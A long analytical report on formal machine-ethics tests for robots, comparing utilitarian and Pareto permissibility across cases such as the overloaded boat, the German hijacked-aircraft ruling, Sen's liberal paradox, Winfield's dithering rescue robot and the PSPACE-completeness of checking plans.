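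*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger survey, with nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A preference for saving more lives was among the strongest in the responses. But respondents chose to visit the website, so they are not a random sample of any population. Kim and colleagues add that the team that inferred utilities from the responses assumed people were deciding in a utilitarian way, so those utilities can't show that people approve of adding up gains and losses across people.

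Both kinds of study also leave out the hardest question, which is whether a robot may let one person die to spare a great many people something minor. Their choices between one person and several only compare deaths with deaths, and in those cases the sum, leximin and limited aggregation all favour saving the larger group. An experiment would have to include the harder question to separate these views.

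*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a program that chooses a car's path by the risk it imposes on each road user, where risk combines the probability of a collision with the likely harm. The program considers the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, how equally the risks fall, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Its developers tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Minimising the total risk and minimising the worst-off person's risk can lead to different choices. Suppose one path gives three people risks of 1, 1 and 9, and another gives each of them 5. Minimising the total would select the first path, at 11 against 15, while minimising the worst-off person's risk would select the second, at 5 against 9.

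These numbers are probabilities of harm, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a robot that knows the outcome. A car can often spread a risk among several people, but that may be impossible once it is certain that somebody will die.

In 2017 an ethics commission on automated driving, appointed by the German government, published twenty rules. The ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

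The ban on offsetting and the allowance for reducing injuries look inconsistent, but one way to reconcile them is by when the choice is made. Before any journey, software that causes fewer injuries can lower everybody's risk, so nobody has to lose for others to gain. In an emergency, the car would be choosing between particular people. This distinction is of little help in choosing a robot's action when it is always known whom each option would harm.

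The commission's rules were recommendations, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made some of them binding. Under the law, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and, when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law does not repeat the ban on offsetting, so it leaves open whether a car may consider how many people it would save.

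## Whether rights can forbid an option that is worse for no one

Aggregation is difficult because some people lose so that others can gain. In other cases, an agent can save people by killing someone who would die anyway, so apparently nobody loses. Suppose terrorists are about to crash a hijacked airliner into a populated area. If the air force shoots it down, it will fall on empty land. The passengers will die either way, but shooting the plane down will save the people on the ground.

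Kuhnert and colleagues give this case the same causal model as the boat case, with the passengers replacing the heaviest man and the plane hitting the populated area replacing the boat sinking. Shooting dominates holding fire, so both tests require it, however many passengers there are. With 200 passengers, one person on the ground and one unit of utility per life, shooting totals −200 + 1 = −199 and holding fire totals −200 − 1 = −201, so the tests require the air force to kill 200 people to save one.

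### Whether the victims lose anything

The heaviest man on the boat would have died even if the crew had left him alone. So if what matters is how people's lives go, he has no complaint to set against the one the other three would have if they were left to die. All four might even have agreed in advance to a rule of throwing the heaviest person overboard. If none of them knew who that would be, the rule would raise each person's chance of surviving such an emergency from zero to 3/4.

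However, someone usually loses at least a little. The man loses his last few minutes on deck, and the passengers lose the rest of their flight. Suppose the modeller adds the consequence "he dies some minutes early", with a small negative utility. Throwing him overboard now has a bad consequence that refraining lacks, so it no longer dominates, and the Pareto test permits both options. The utilitarian test still requires the crew to throw him overboard, because three lives outweigh the few minutes he loses.

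Suppose a ship is certain to sink and drown everyone aboard, and a sailor can push a man off it early for fun. If a modeller ignores the minutes of life the man loses, the two options have the same total and neither dominates, so both tests permit the sailor to drown him. Counting those minutes makes both tests forbid it. But the Pareto test then no longer requires the crew to throw the heaviest man overboard when this would save three people, because he would lose minutes too.

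### A right not to be killed

An action can violate someone's rights without leaving him worse off. If a care robot reads Mr Smith's diary, tells nobody and makes no use of what it learns, his life goes just as well as before, but the robot has still invaded his privacy. Perhaps a right not to be killed works the same way, as a limit on what others may do to a person rather than a guarantee of how well his life will go.

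A hospital case makes this plausible. A patient will certainly die within the hour, and by then his organs will be useless. If a doctor kills him now, she can use them to save three other patients. Apart from the lost hour, the outcomes match those of the boat. One person dies in either case, and three more die if the doctor refrains. The two tests therefore require her to kill him, though most people would think this plainly wrong. A defender of the tests could say that the hour matters. The Pareto test would then no longer require the killing, but it would still permit it, and the utilitarian test would still require it.

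The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the rest can go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

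Jim can refuse or shoot any one of the twenty villagers, and whoever he shoots would have died anyway. Each shooting dominates refusing and none dominates another, so the Pareto test permits any of the shootings and forbids refusal. The utilitarian test gives the same result. Williams thought this was probably the right answer but denied that it was obviously right. He objected that utilitarianism makes Jim as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes, and so gives no weight to the fact that the killing would be his own act. He thought this threatens Jim's integrity, because it requires him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which action produces the most utility.

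Integrity gives the robots in these models little reason to refuse, since they have no commitments to betray. But if people know that a robot will kill one person whenever somebody credibly threatens to kill twenty, they can use such threats to make it kill. The modeller should therefore include any later threats that accepting the captain's offer would encourage. If those threats would lead to other people's deaths, shooting no longer dominates refusing.

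The philosopher Frances Kamm offers two ideas about when a victim's fate matters. The first supports the tests. Someone we let die loses only life he would have had with our help, whereas someone we kill usually loses life he would have had without it. The heaviest man had almost no life of the second kind to lose, so throwing him overboard lacks one of the features that usually make killing worse than letting die. It still has others, since the crew attack him and he may be struggling to stay aboard.

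Kamm's second idea, which she discusses in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), is the principle of secondary permissibility. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could stop it by pushing a man into its path, where he would lose a leg. Kamm thinks this would ordinarily be wrong. But suppose the bystander could also permissibly turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill the man, and would do this if they didn't push him. The bystander may then push him instead, because losing a leg is better for him than dying.

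Here, what would otherwise happen to the victim makes a normally forbidden act permissible, but only because the bystander would be permitted to inflict it on him. The principle does not cover the boat, where the sea would kill the man, or the airliner, where the hijackers would be committing murder. It also differs from the two tests, under which adding an option can never make a forbidden one permissible.

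### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed a law for this situation. Its Aviation Security Act, in force from January 2005, allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use against human lives, if nothing else would stop it. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) reports that President Horst Köhler signed the bill but urged the country's highest court to review it.

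The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane can escape neither the hijackers nor the state's missile. According to the court, a state that shoots them down treats them as "mere objects" in an operation to rescue others, which violates their dignity and their right to life.

The court gave two answers to the claim that the passengers are doomed anyway. First, the constitution protects each person's life and dignity equally, however long that person has left to live. Second, officials usually cannot establish that the passengers are doomed. An association of pilots told the court that fighter planes can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims generally remain a matter of speculation until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on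 board can change within seconds. The passengers might also do something that makes shooting unnecessary.

Only the first answer applies to a robot that knows the consequences. The court did not make the first answer depend on the second, although it said that authorising such killings was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist". The court's view therefore seems to conflict with both tests even when the consequences are known.

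Supporters of the law had other arguments, and the court rejected each of them:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down when they board a plane. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- Hostages are not part of the weapon. To regard them as part of it is to treat them as things.
- Even if citizens sometimes have a duty to die to save the state from destruction, which the court left open, hijackings of this kind do not threaten the state's existence.
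- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means to do so.

The second point is also relevant to the boat. One might call the heaviest man part of the threat because his weight is helping to sink it, but he is no more to blame for this than a hostage is for the weight of the plane.

The court would have allowed the state to shoot down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers. Attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time by giving up, so the state can hold them to the consequences without treating them as mere objects. (The provision was void even for these cases, because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.) If the model contains only deaths, neither the utilitarian test nor the Pareto test can distinguish attackers from innocent people aboard. A modeller could give attackers' deaths a utility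 of 0, but both tests would still require the air force to shoot whoever was aboard.

The court relied heavily on the difference between killing people and failing to protect them. The state normally has wide discretion over how to protect people, but it may not kill innocent people to do so. Someone on the ground could object that this gives the passengers' last minutes priority over the rest of her life. The court would reply that she has a claim to protection, but not to protection that involves killing innocent people. This position is coherent, but people who care mainly about what happens to the victims will find it hard to accept.

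The court was also judging a statute, and it expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a plane without authority. A robot's program is more like the statute than a pilot's decision, because its designers authorise the killing in advance for every case that fits the description.

### Whether throwing the man causes his death

The do-no-harm principle, as Lindner and Möllney define it, permits throwing the heaviest man overboard, although a simple rule against doing harm would seem to agree with the court. The principle permits an action exactly when the action causes none of the bad consequences that occur, and HERA counts only but-for causes. If we set a1 (throwing the man overboard) to false in the boat model, the ship sinks and he drowns anyway. Throwing him is therefore not a but-for cause of his death.

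This is hard to believe about a man who drowns because the crew threw him into the sea. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example to explain the problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although it clearly broke the bottle.

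Halpern's solution is to hold some of the other facts fixed. In his definition, X is a cause of Y if three conditions hold:

1. X and Y both happened.
2. There is a set of variables (possibly empty) such that, if X had been different and these variables had kept their actual values, Y would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference to the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

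The same method works for the boat. The boat stays afloat when the crew throw the man overboard, so we hold c1 at false. If we also set a1 to false, then the man lives, since c2 := a1 ∨ c1. The throw therefore caused his death. We imagine the overloaded boat staying afloat with him aboard, strange as that may seem, only to separate how he actually died from how he would have died otherwise.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions also allow variables to be set to values they did not actually have, subject to further conditions. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under his 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so the throw is a cause under all three.

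The result depends on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out the ship and writes that the man dies whatever the crew do, no variable can be held fixed in a way that would save him, so the throw is not a cause of his death even under Halpern's definition.

Lindner and colleagues say in a footnote that Halpern's definitions that go beyond but-for causation are not relevant to their purposes, but they are relevant to the do-no-harm principle, which would forbid the throw under Halpern's definition. The principle would still permit refraining, which never causes anything in these models, so the crew could let all four people drown without breaking the rule. Lindner and colleagues' version of do-no-harm for plans still permits the throw, because the man would die even if the crew skipped it.

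### Why double effect still permits the throw

HERA's version of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but never as a means, has five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The action's direct consequences have a total utility above zero.

Throwing the man overboard has a utility of 0 as an action, and the crew intend only that the three others survive, so the first three conditions hold. The fourth also holds, because if we set the man's death to false and change nothing else, the ship still floats and the three still live, so his death is not a means to their survival. The same is true under Halpern's definition, because no equation makes the ship or the three others depend on his death. For the fifth condition, the total utility is 3 under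 the but-for test, which includes only the survival of the three, and 2 under Halpern's definition, which also includes the man's death. Double effect therefore permits the throw under either definition.

Lindner and colleagues explain this verdict differently. They say the throw may seem to violate the fourth condition but does not, because it is not a but-for cause of the man's death. That explanation would fail under Halpern's definition, but the verdict does not depend on it, because the fourth condition concerns the effects of the man's death rather than its causes.

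| Principle | Throw, but-for causation | Throw, Halpern's definition | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian test | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Pareto test | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Do no harm (single action) | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Double effect | Permits | Permits | No verdict |

The airliner case has the same model, so the table applies to it too. The German court's conclusion matches that of do-no-harm with Halpern's definition, which forbids shooting and permits holding fire. The court also said that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others". They are not a means in HERA's sense, because the missile would save the people on the ground just as well if the plane were empty. The court may mean that the state uses people as a means whenever it decides, without asking them, that they must die for others. A robot's designer who agreed would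 have to add that rule separately.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use another test for means. Roughly, a harm is a side effect if the good result would still come about without the people and objects involved in the harm. Without the passengers, shooting down the plane would still save the people on the ground. Without the heaviest man, the boat would presumably never have been in danger. Both deaths therefore seem to be side effects. By contrast, without the large man on the footbridge, nobody could stop the trolley by pushing him, so his death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect". They also require the good to exceed the harm by a chosen amount, so a designer who set that amount at 5 would forbid the throw.

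One can still object that the crew use the man, even if they have no use for his death. They save the others by forcing him off the boat. Suppose the modeller adds c4, "the crew force him off the boat", with a utility of −1, and changes the equations to

c4 := a1
c1 := ¬c4
c2 := c4 ∨ c1
c3 := c1.

If c4 is now set to false, the ship sinks and the three die, so forcing him off is a bad means to a good result and double effect forbids the throw. The Pareto test permits both options, because refraining avoids c4. The utilitarian test still requires the throw, although the throw's total has fallen from 2 to 1. It is unclear how finely to separate a harm from the act that causes it, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

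### Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity

In the boat case, the crew could avoid the conflict by asking the heaviest man. If he agrees to jump, they need not violate his rights, and if he would rather stay, the preference for throwing him is not unanimous. But *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that rights can conflict with something that everybody wants.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Mr A is a prude and Mr B is not. A would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose B to its influence. B would most like A to read it, because he enjoys the thought of A's discomfort, and would rather read it himself than see it wasted. Their rankings from best to worst are:

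- A: nobody reads it, A reads it, B reads it;
- B: A reads it, B reads it, nobody reads it.

Suppose each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. A's right makes nobody reading it better than A reading it, and B's right makes B reading it better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer A reading it to B reading it, so each of the three options is worse than another.

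The general proof needs only two people who each have the final say over one pair of options. Suppose the first person decides between w and x, and the second between y and z. From best to worst, the first ranks the options z, w, x, y, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Then w beats x by the first person's right, x beats y because both prefer it, y beats z by the second person's right, and z beats w because both prefer it, so every option loses to another. If the two pairs share an option, as in the example of the book, three options are enough to produce the same kind of cycle. If both people have the final say over the same pair, a conflict arises whenever they disagree about it.

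A library robot that tried to obey the two men's rights and the Pareto test would have no permissible option. The Pareto test, applied to the men's preferences, would forbid giving the book to B. A's right would forbid giving it to A, and B's right would forbid withholding it from everyone. Adding up the men's preference satisfaction would not help, because any sum with positive weights also ranks B reading the book below A reading it, so the utilitarian test would have to override one man's right.

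Sen took this as a reason to doubt that the Pareto principle always holds. One reply is that the robot should ignore some preferences, such as A's wish to keep the book from B, which is about B's life rather than A's. If reading the book gives A a welfare of −1 and B a welfare of 1, and neither man's welfare depends on what the other reads, then giving it to B produces (0, 1). This dominates both withholding it (0, 0) and giving it to A (−1, 0), so a test based on each person's own welfare avoids the conflict here. However, such a test also ignores preferences that we may want to respect, such as the heaviest man's wish to save his friends.

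The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If A insists on not reading the book, B will exercise his own right and read it, which is the outcome A likes least. A does better to give up his right and read it himself. But A can have a reason to waive his right and still not waive it. B would also have to keep away from the book afterwards, and somebody might have to watch him. A robot that inferred a waiver from people's preferences would come close to the fiction of consent that the German court rejected.

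In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights remove some options rather than rank outcomes, and that any ranking applies to the options left. This is easy to program, because the robot can delete the options that would violate a right and apply the Pareto test to the others. Some option will pass as long as the rights leave at least one. On the boat, the robot would delete the option of throwing the man overboard because it would violate his right, so refraining would be the only option left and would pass. Three more people would die as a result, and the robot would make the same choice if thirty more would die. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs rights that give way when enough is at stake, and must decide where to set that threshold.

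### What people think about killing the doomed

Psychologists have some evidence about whether a victim's fate matters to people. In the experiment by Kuhnert and colleagues, most participants found the boat dilemma easier than the dilemmas in which acting and refraining have different victims. But in follow-up ratings, the two sides gave similar scores for the difference in difficulty. Those who found the trolley dilemma harder than the boat rated the difference at 50 out of 100 on average, and those who found the boat harder rated it at 44.

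Kuhnert and colleagues modelled the hijacked airliner but did not test it. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), a summary of the same experiment, makes clear that the boat was the only dilemma tested in which the victim would die anyway. Participants were also told to aim at saving lives. Anyone who thought it wrong to drown the man had no way to say this, so the results cannot show that people reject a right not to be thrown overboard.

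Huebner, Hauser and Pettit (2011) ran five experiments on whether people think it is permissible to harm someone as a means to a greater good. People found the harm more permissible if it left the victim no worse off than he would otherwise have been, which the researchers called a "Pareto" harm. They found it less permissible if the agent had to touch the victim. In a study of more than a hundred people, Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) also found that participants were more willing to approve of a killing when the victim's death was inevitable. These findings fit the idea that what would have happened to the victim anyway affects people's judgments but does not fully determine them, since physical contact would make no difference if it did.

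People may therefore judge the boat and the airliner differently even though the two cases have the same causal model. *MoCa* (2023), which compares the moral judgements of language models with those of people, lists whether someone could have avoided the harm as one factor in such judgements. Another is what the agent acts on. People usually prefer acting on the instrument of harm to redirecting the harm towards other victims. A missile acts on the instrument, which is the plane, whereas the boat's crew have to act on the man himself.

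Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* provided a much larger, though less scientific, test of the airliner case. In the play, a fighter pilot stands trial for shooting down a hijacked plane with 164 people aboard that was heading for a stadium holding 70,000. The audience decides the verdict, and when German television broadcast a film version in 2016, about 87% of the viewers who voted acquitted him. These voters were self-selected, and they were judging a man's guilt, which the court had left open, rather than a law. The case also involved saving 70,000 people, so the votes are little evidence about whether the air force may kill 200 passengers to save one person on the ground.

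## What to do when several options pass, and in a series of choices

Several options may pass a permissibility test, but the robot can take only one. Under the utilitarian test, this happens only when options tie for the greatest total utility. Under the Pareto test, it also happens when each of two options is better than the other in some respect, as in the trolley case.

### Ties and incomparable options

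Improving one option slightly can show whether two options tie or are incomparable. Suppose a robot can save either Ann or Ben, and the total utility is the same either way. If saving Ben would also save his dog, and nothing else changed, the utilitarian test would require the robot to save Ben. The Pareto test would still permit either rescue, because saving Ben is worse for Ann with or without the dog. The original two options therefore tie under the utilitarian test but are incomparable under the Pareto test.

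Suppose a robot has up to three options. X gives Ann 3 units of utility and Ben 0, Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and Z gives Ann 0 and Ben 2. Z dominates Y, but X is incomparable with both.

Sen distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which no alternative beats. The Pareto test permits the maximal options.

| Available options | Best | Maximal |
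|---|---|---|
| X and Y | None | X and Y |
| Y and Z | Z | Z |
| X, Y and Z | None | X and Z |

Sen (1997) gives one reason to accept a maximal option in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. People may have to choose before they have finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". A robot that acted only on a best option would do nothing when offered X and Y, like the donkey in the old story that starves between two haystacks because neither is better. If doing nothing gives Ann and Ben (0, 0), both X and Y dominate it, so doing nothing is the only one of the three options that the Pareto test forbids.

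The table also shows that Y passes alongside X but fails once Z is available, although X and Y are unchanged. Y fails because choosing it would waste a unit of Ben's utility that the robot could have provided by choosing Z. Y fails even if the robot takes X, which is still allowed. A new option can rule out only the options it dominates, so the Pareto test is much less sensitive to extra options than the scaling formulas that let a very bad option change the winner.

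Still, a programmer could easily get this wrong. A program that stored "X and Y are equally good" after the first choice could wrongly permit Y in the third. Under the utilitarian test, two options that both pass when the list is short have equal totals, so they will either both pass or both fail when more options are added. Economists call this regularity property beta. The Pareto test lacks it, which supports Sen's argument that the regularities assumed in standard models of rational choice need significant modification.

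### A robot that could not settle on whom to save

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a real robot a choice between two rescues. The robot, called A after Asimov, had a "consequence engine" that simulated the robot and its surroundings, including any other robots nearby. Every half second it could simulate about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and score the danger of each.

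In their illustration, a person walks towards a hole. If the robot stands still, it is safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it moves into her path, they collide at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them. A's rule was to choose the action that left the person in the least danger, even at some risk to itself. If all its actions left her equally safe, it chose the one that was safest for itself.

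In the experiment, the hole was a virtual square 60 cm across, and other small robots, which couldn't detect the hole, stood in for people. When A drove into the path of one of them, that robot's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. On its own, A always avoided the hole, and when one other robot was in danger, A rescued it in every run.

The third trial had two robots heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, gives the results of 33 runs:

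| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

Robot A had enough time to rescue one robot in every run. The videos showed that it sometimes started towards one, detected the other and changed course until it was too late to rescue either. When it succeeded, small differences in the robots' starting positions and timing had usually made one of them appear to be in danger first.

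If each rescued robot counts equally, heading for either one passes the utilitarian test because the totals tie. At each half second, A was therefore taking an action that the test permits, but in 14 runs the series of choices ended as badly as standing still would have.

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule to choose between the two robots but decided against it because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should determine such a rule. That is a good reason not to program A to prefer one victim to another, but a weaker reason to let A dither, since any rule that made it commit to one of them would have been better than letting it save neither.

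In their later slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) blame the dithering on A's lack of memory, since it started afresh every half second. They also consider having A remember its first decision and stick to it, but call this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, where sticking to the first decision would probably have saved one robot in most of the failed runs. But it would be a bad rule if the first robot turned away from the hole by itself or moved out of reach. A better rule would be to keep to a decision until another option is clearly better.

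Asimov had already considered the problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots that foresee equal misery either way choose at random and then stick to their choice. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted the passage. Dithering is harmless when there is enough time. Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine* shows a later robot, programmed by Dieter Vanderelst, that was indecisive but could still save both.

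A machine ethics course at the University of Edinburgh uses HERA to model the same dilemma and adds that stepping in front of people causes them a small discomfort. The utilitarian test still requires a rescue. But if the discomfort counts as a separate bad consequence, the Pareto test permits the robot to save nobody, just as it permitted leaving Ann unvaccinated. Applying dominance to people instead of consequences again corrects this.

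### From Z to X to Y

Dithering can also make things worse than they were at the start. Suppose a household robot is bringing Ben a hot dinner (Z) when Ann asks for help getting to a concert (X). The robot turns to help her but goes back to Ben before it has done her any good, and by then his dinner is cold (Y).

Going from Z to X passes the Pareto test, because X is better for Ann. Going from X to Y also passes, because Y is better for Ben. But the two steps together take the robot from (0, 2) to (0, 1), which is worse for Ben and no better for Ann.

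This can't happen under the utilitarian test. The totals for Z, X and Y are 2, 3 and 1, so the test requires the first change and forbids the second. The test permits a change only if the new option's total is at least as great as the old one's, so no series of permitted changes can lower the total.

Philosophers call a similar sequence a money pump. A trader offers someone a series of exchanges that each look acceptable but together leave the person with a worse version of what they started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

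Elliott Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that someone with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they turned down earlier. The household robot turned down Z to help Ann, and Z dominates Y, so under this rule it would keep helping her.

One objection to Thornley's rule is that the past should not matter. Suppose two robots are helping Ann and could each switch to Y. One gave up Z on the way, while the other never had the chance to choose it. They face the same options with the same consequences, but Thornley's rule lets only the second robot switch. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on what one can still reach. But the past often matters in ethics, such as when someone has made a promise.

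Ben might have a better objection. Once his hot dinner is gone, the rule forbids the robot to bring him a cold one because the robot could have brought him something better earlier, so he gets 0 instead of 1. But even without the rule, the Pareto test would have let the robot stay with Ann, so the test never guaranteed Ben the cold dinner.

A simpler remedy is for the robot to change course only if the new option dominates its current one. It would then never have left Ben. The Pareto test permits both changes but requires neither, so incomparability leads to the loss only if the robot also chooses carelessly among the options that pass.

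A harder case for the Pareto test involves two separate choices. On Monday the robot can give Ann 3 units of utility or Ben 1, and on Tuesday it can give Ann 1 or Ben 3. Suppose each person's utilities add up over the two days.

| Monday | Tuesday | Ann and Ben's totals |
|---|---|---|
| Help Ann | Help Ann | (4, 0) |
| Help Ann | Help Ben | (3, 3) |
| Help Ben | Help Ann | (1, 1) |
| Help Ben | Help Ben | (0, 4) |

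Both options pass on each day, so a robot that judges the days separately may end up with (1, 1) when it could have had (3, 3). Remembering the option it turned down on Monday would not be enough to avoid this, because the robot would also need to know that helping Ann that day could have led to (3, 3).

A robot that gave Ann's and Ben's utilities fixed positive weights, a and b, would never choose (1, 1). It would help Ben on Monday only if b were at least 3a, and Ann on Tuesday only if a were at least 3b, and these conditions can't both hold. This is a strong argument for complete rankings, because the weights don't have to be correct as long as they stay constant. But constant weights can also make the robot help the same person every day. A robot that knows both days' options in advance can avoid (1, 1) without any weights by applying the Pareto test to the four plans in the table.

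### Saving nobody, one person or two

Sometimes a forbidden option causes the difficulty. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) discusses a case from the philosopher Joe Horton in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice.

It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a great deal to ask. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other without losing anything more. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains the difference by saying that keeping your arms is the only interest you may put ahead of saving the children here, so once you have given up your arms, nothing excuses saving only one child.

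The Pareto test gives exactly these verdicts. Let keeping your arms be worth 5 to you and survival be worth 10 to each child.

| Option | You | First child | Second child | Total | Pareto test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Permits |
| Save one | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Forbids |
| Save both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Permits |

This has the same structure as X, Y and Z. Saving both dominates saving one, but saving nobody is incomparable with either. The utilitarian test requires saving both.

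Now suppose you dislike the second child and will not save both. Horton points out that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, it seems you ought to take the permissible one. That would mean you should save nobody rather than save one, which is hard to believe.

Horton's solution is that if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you are not permitted to do nothing. You ought to save both and, failing that, to save one. Pummer has two objections. This implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, since their willingness made the sacrifice obligatory. It also asks more of generous people than of selfish ones, because keeping your arms and saving nobody is wrong only if you were willing to lose them.

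Pummer instead denies that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one. He imagines that by dropping to your death in a pit of red-hot coals, you can save either a hundred children or the same hundred and another child's foot. You may refuse to die, and it would be wrong to save only the hundred, because you would be neglecting the foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to say that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that some permissions are conditional, so that if you are not going to save both children, you may save one.

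A robot can work out conditional permissions by deleting the option that somebody has ruled out and applying the Pareto test again. With "save both" deleted, saving one and saving nobody both pass. The procedure also works for Pummer's example of someone who can murder brutally, murder gently or not murder at all. If they are going to murder, they ought to do it gently, and the test gives this result because the gentle murder dominates the brutal one once not murdering is deleted. Conditional permissions matter for a robot that advises people, because a bare list of permitted options would lead somebody who refuses to save both children towards saving neither.

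However, Horton permits saving nobody because of the size of the sacrifice, whereas the Pareto test would permit it even if you would suffer only a scratched finger by saving the children. The test would require a robot with no welfare of its own to save both children if it could do so without making anybody worse off.

### Judging whole plans

In the two-day example, (1, 1) passes when the robot judges each day separately but fails when it judges the plan as a whole. Judging steps separately can also forbid a good plan. Suppose a care robot has to wake Mr Smith (−1) before it can give him a medicine worth 5 to him. If it compares only the immediate results, it must let him sleep, since 0 is greater than −1, even though the whole plan totals 4. Lindner and colleagues argue against judging each step alone because a utilitarian robot could then never accept a temporary loss, even one necessary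 for a much greater gain.

In their model, a state is a full list of facts, such as "the lever is to the left" and "the five are alive". Each action has preconditions and effects, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The utilitarian test permits a plan with final state s exactly when

u(s) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′,

where u adds up the utilities of the facts in a state. A reachable state is one that some sequence of actions leads to, whether or not it satisfies the robot's goal. If the best reachable states all fail to satisfy the goal, no plan for the goal passes.

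In a series of choices, the robot has no list of options to go through and must work out which states it could reach. Thirty true-or-false facts allow more than a billion states. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan by this test is PSPACE-complete.

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve when its memory is limited in this way but its time is not. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a program can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

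The first part of the proof shows that the problem is in PSPACE, using a program that is allowed to guess. The program calculates the plan's total utility, guesses a state with a greater total and then guesses, one at a time, a sequence of actions that leads there. If it succeeds, the plan fails the test. It needs to store only the current state, the target and a count of the steps, which takes little memory. By a known theorem, a program that makes no guesses can do the same with roughly the square of the memory, which is still within the limit.

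To show that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, Lindner and colleagues start from one that other researchers have already proved to be PSPACE-complete, namely whether a planning task has any plan at all. They turn any such task into a moral one:

1. Add two facts, g1 and g2, which are both false at the start.
2. Add an action a1, which is always available and makes g1 true.
3. Add an action a2, which is available only in a state that satisfies the original goal, and which makes g2 true.
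4. Make g1 the new goal. Give g1 and g2 a utility of 1 each when true, and give everything else 0.

Now check the plan that consists of a1 alone. It totals 1. The only way to do better is to make g2 true as well, for a total of 2, and the robot can do that exactly when it can reach the original goal. So the plan fails the utilitarian test exactly when the original task has a plan. A fast way to check the moral test would therefore be a fast way to solve any planning task. (The published proof says that a1 alone is the only possible plan. That is a slip, since the robot could also do other things before or after a1, but the argument does not need it.)

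Checking the Pareto test for plans is also PSPACE-complete. The test forbids a plan if some reachable state dominates its final state. This corollary is original to this report and is not in Lindner and colleagues' paper, but the same construction proves it. After a1 alone, g1 is true and g2 is false. Both are good when true, and there are no bad facts, so a state dominates the one after a1 exactly when g1 and g2 are both true in it. The robot can reach such a state exactly when the original task has a plan. The guessing program also works for the Pareto test, because it can check whether one state dominates another by going through the facts one at a time.

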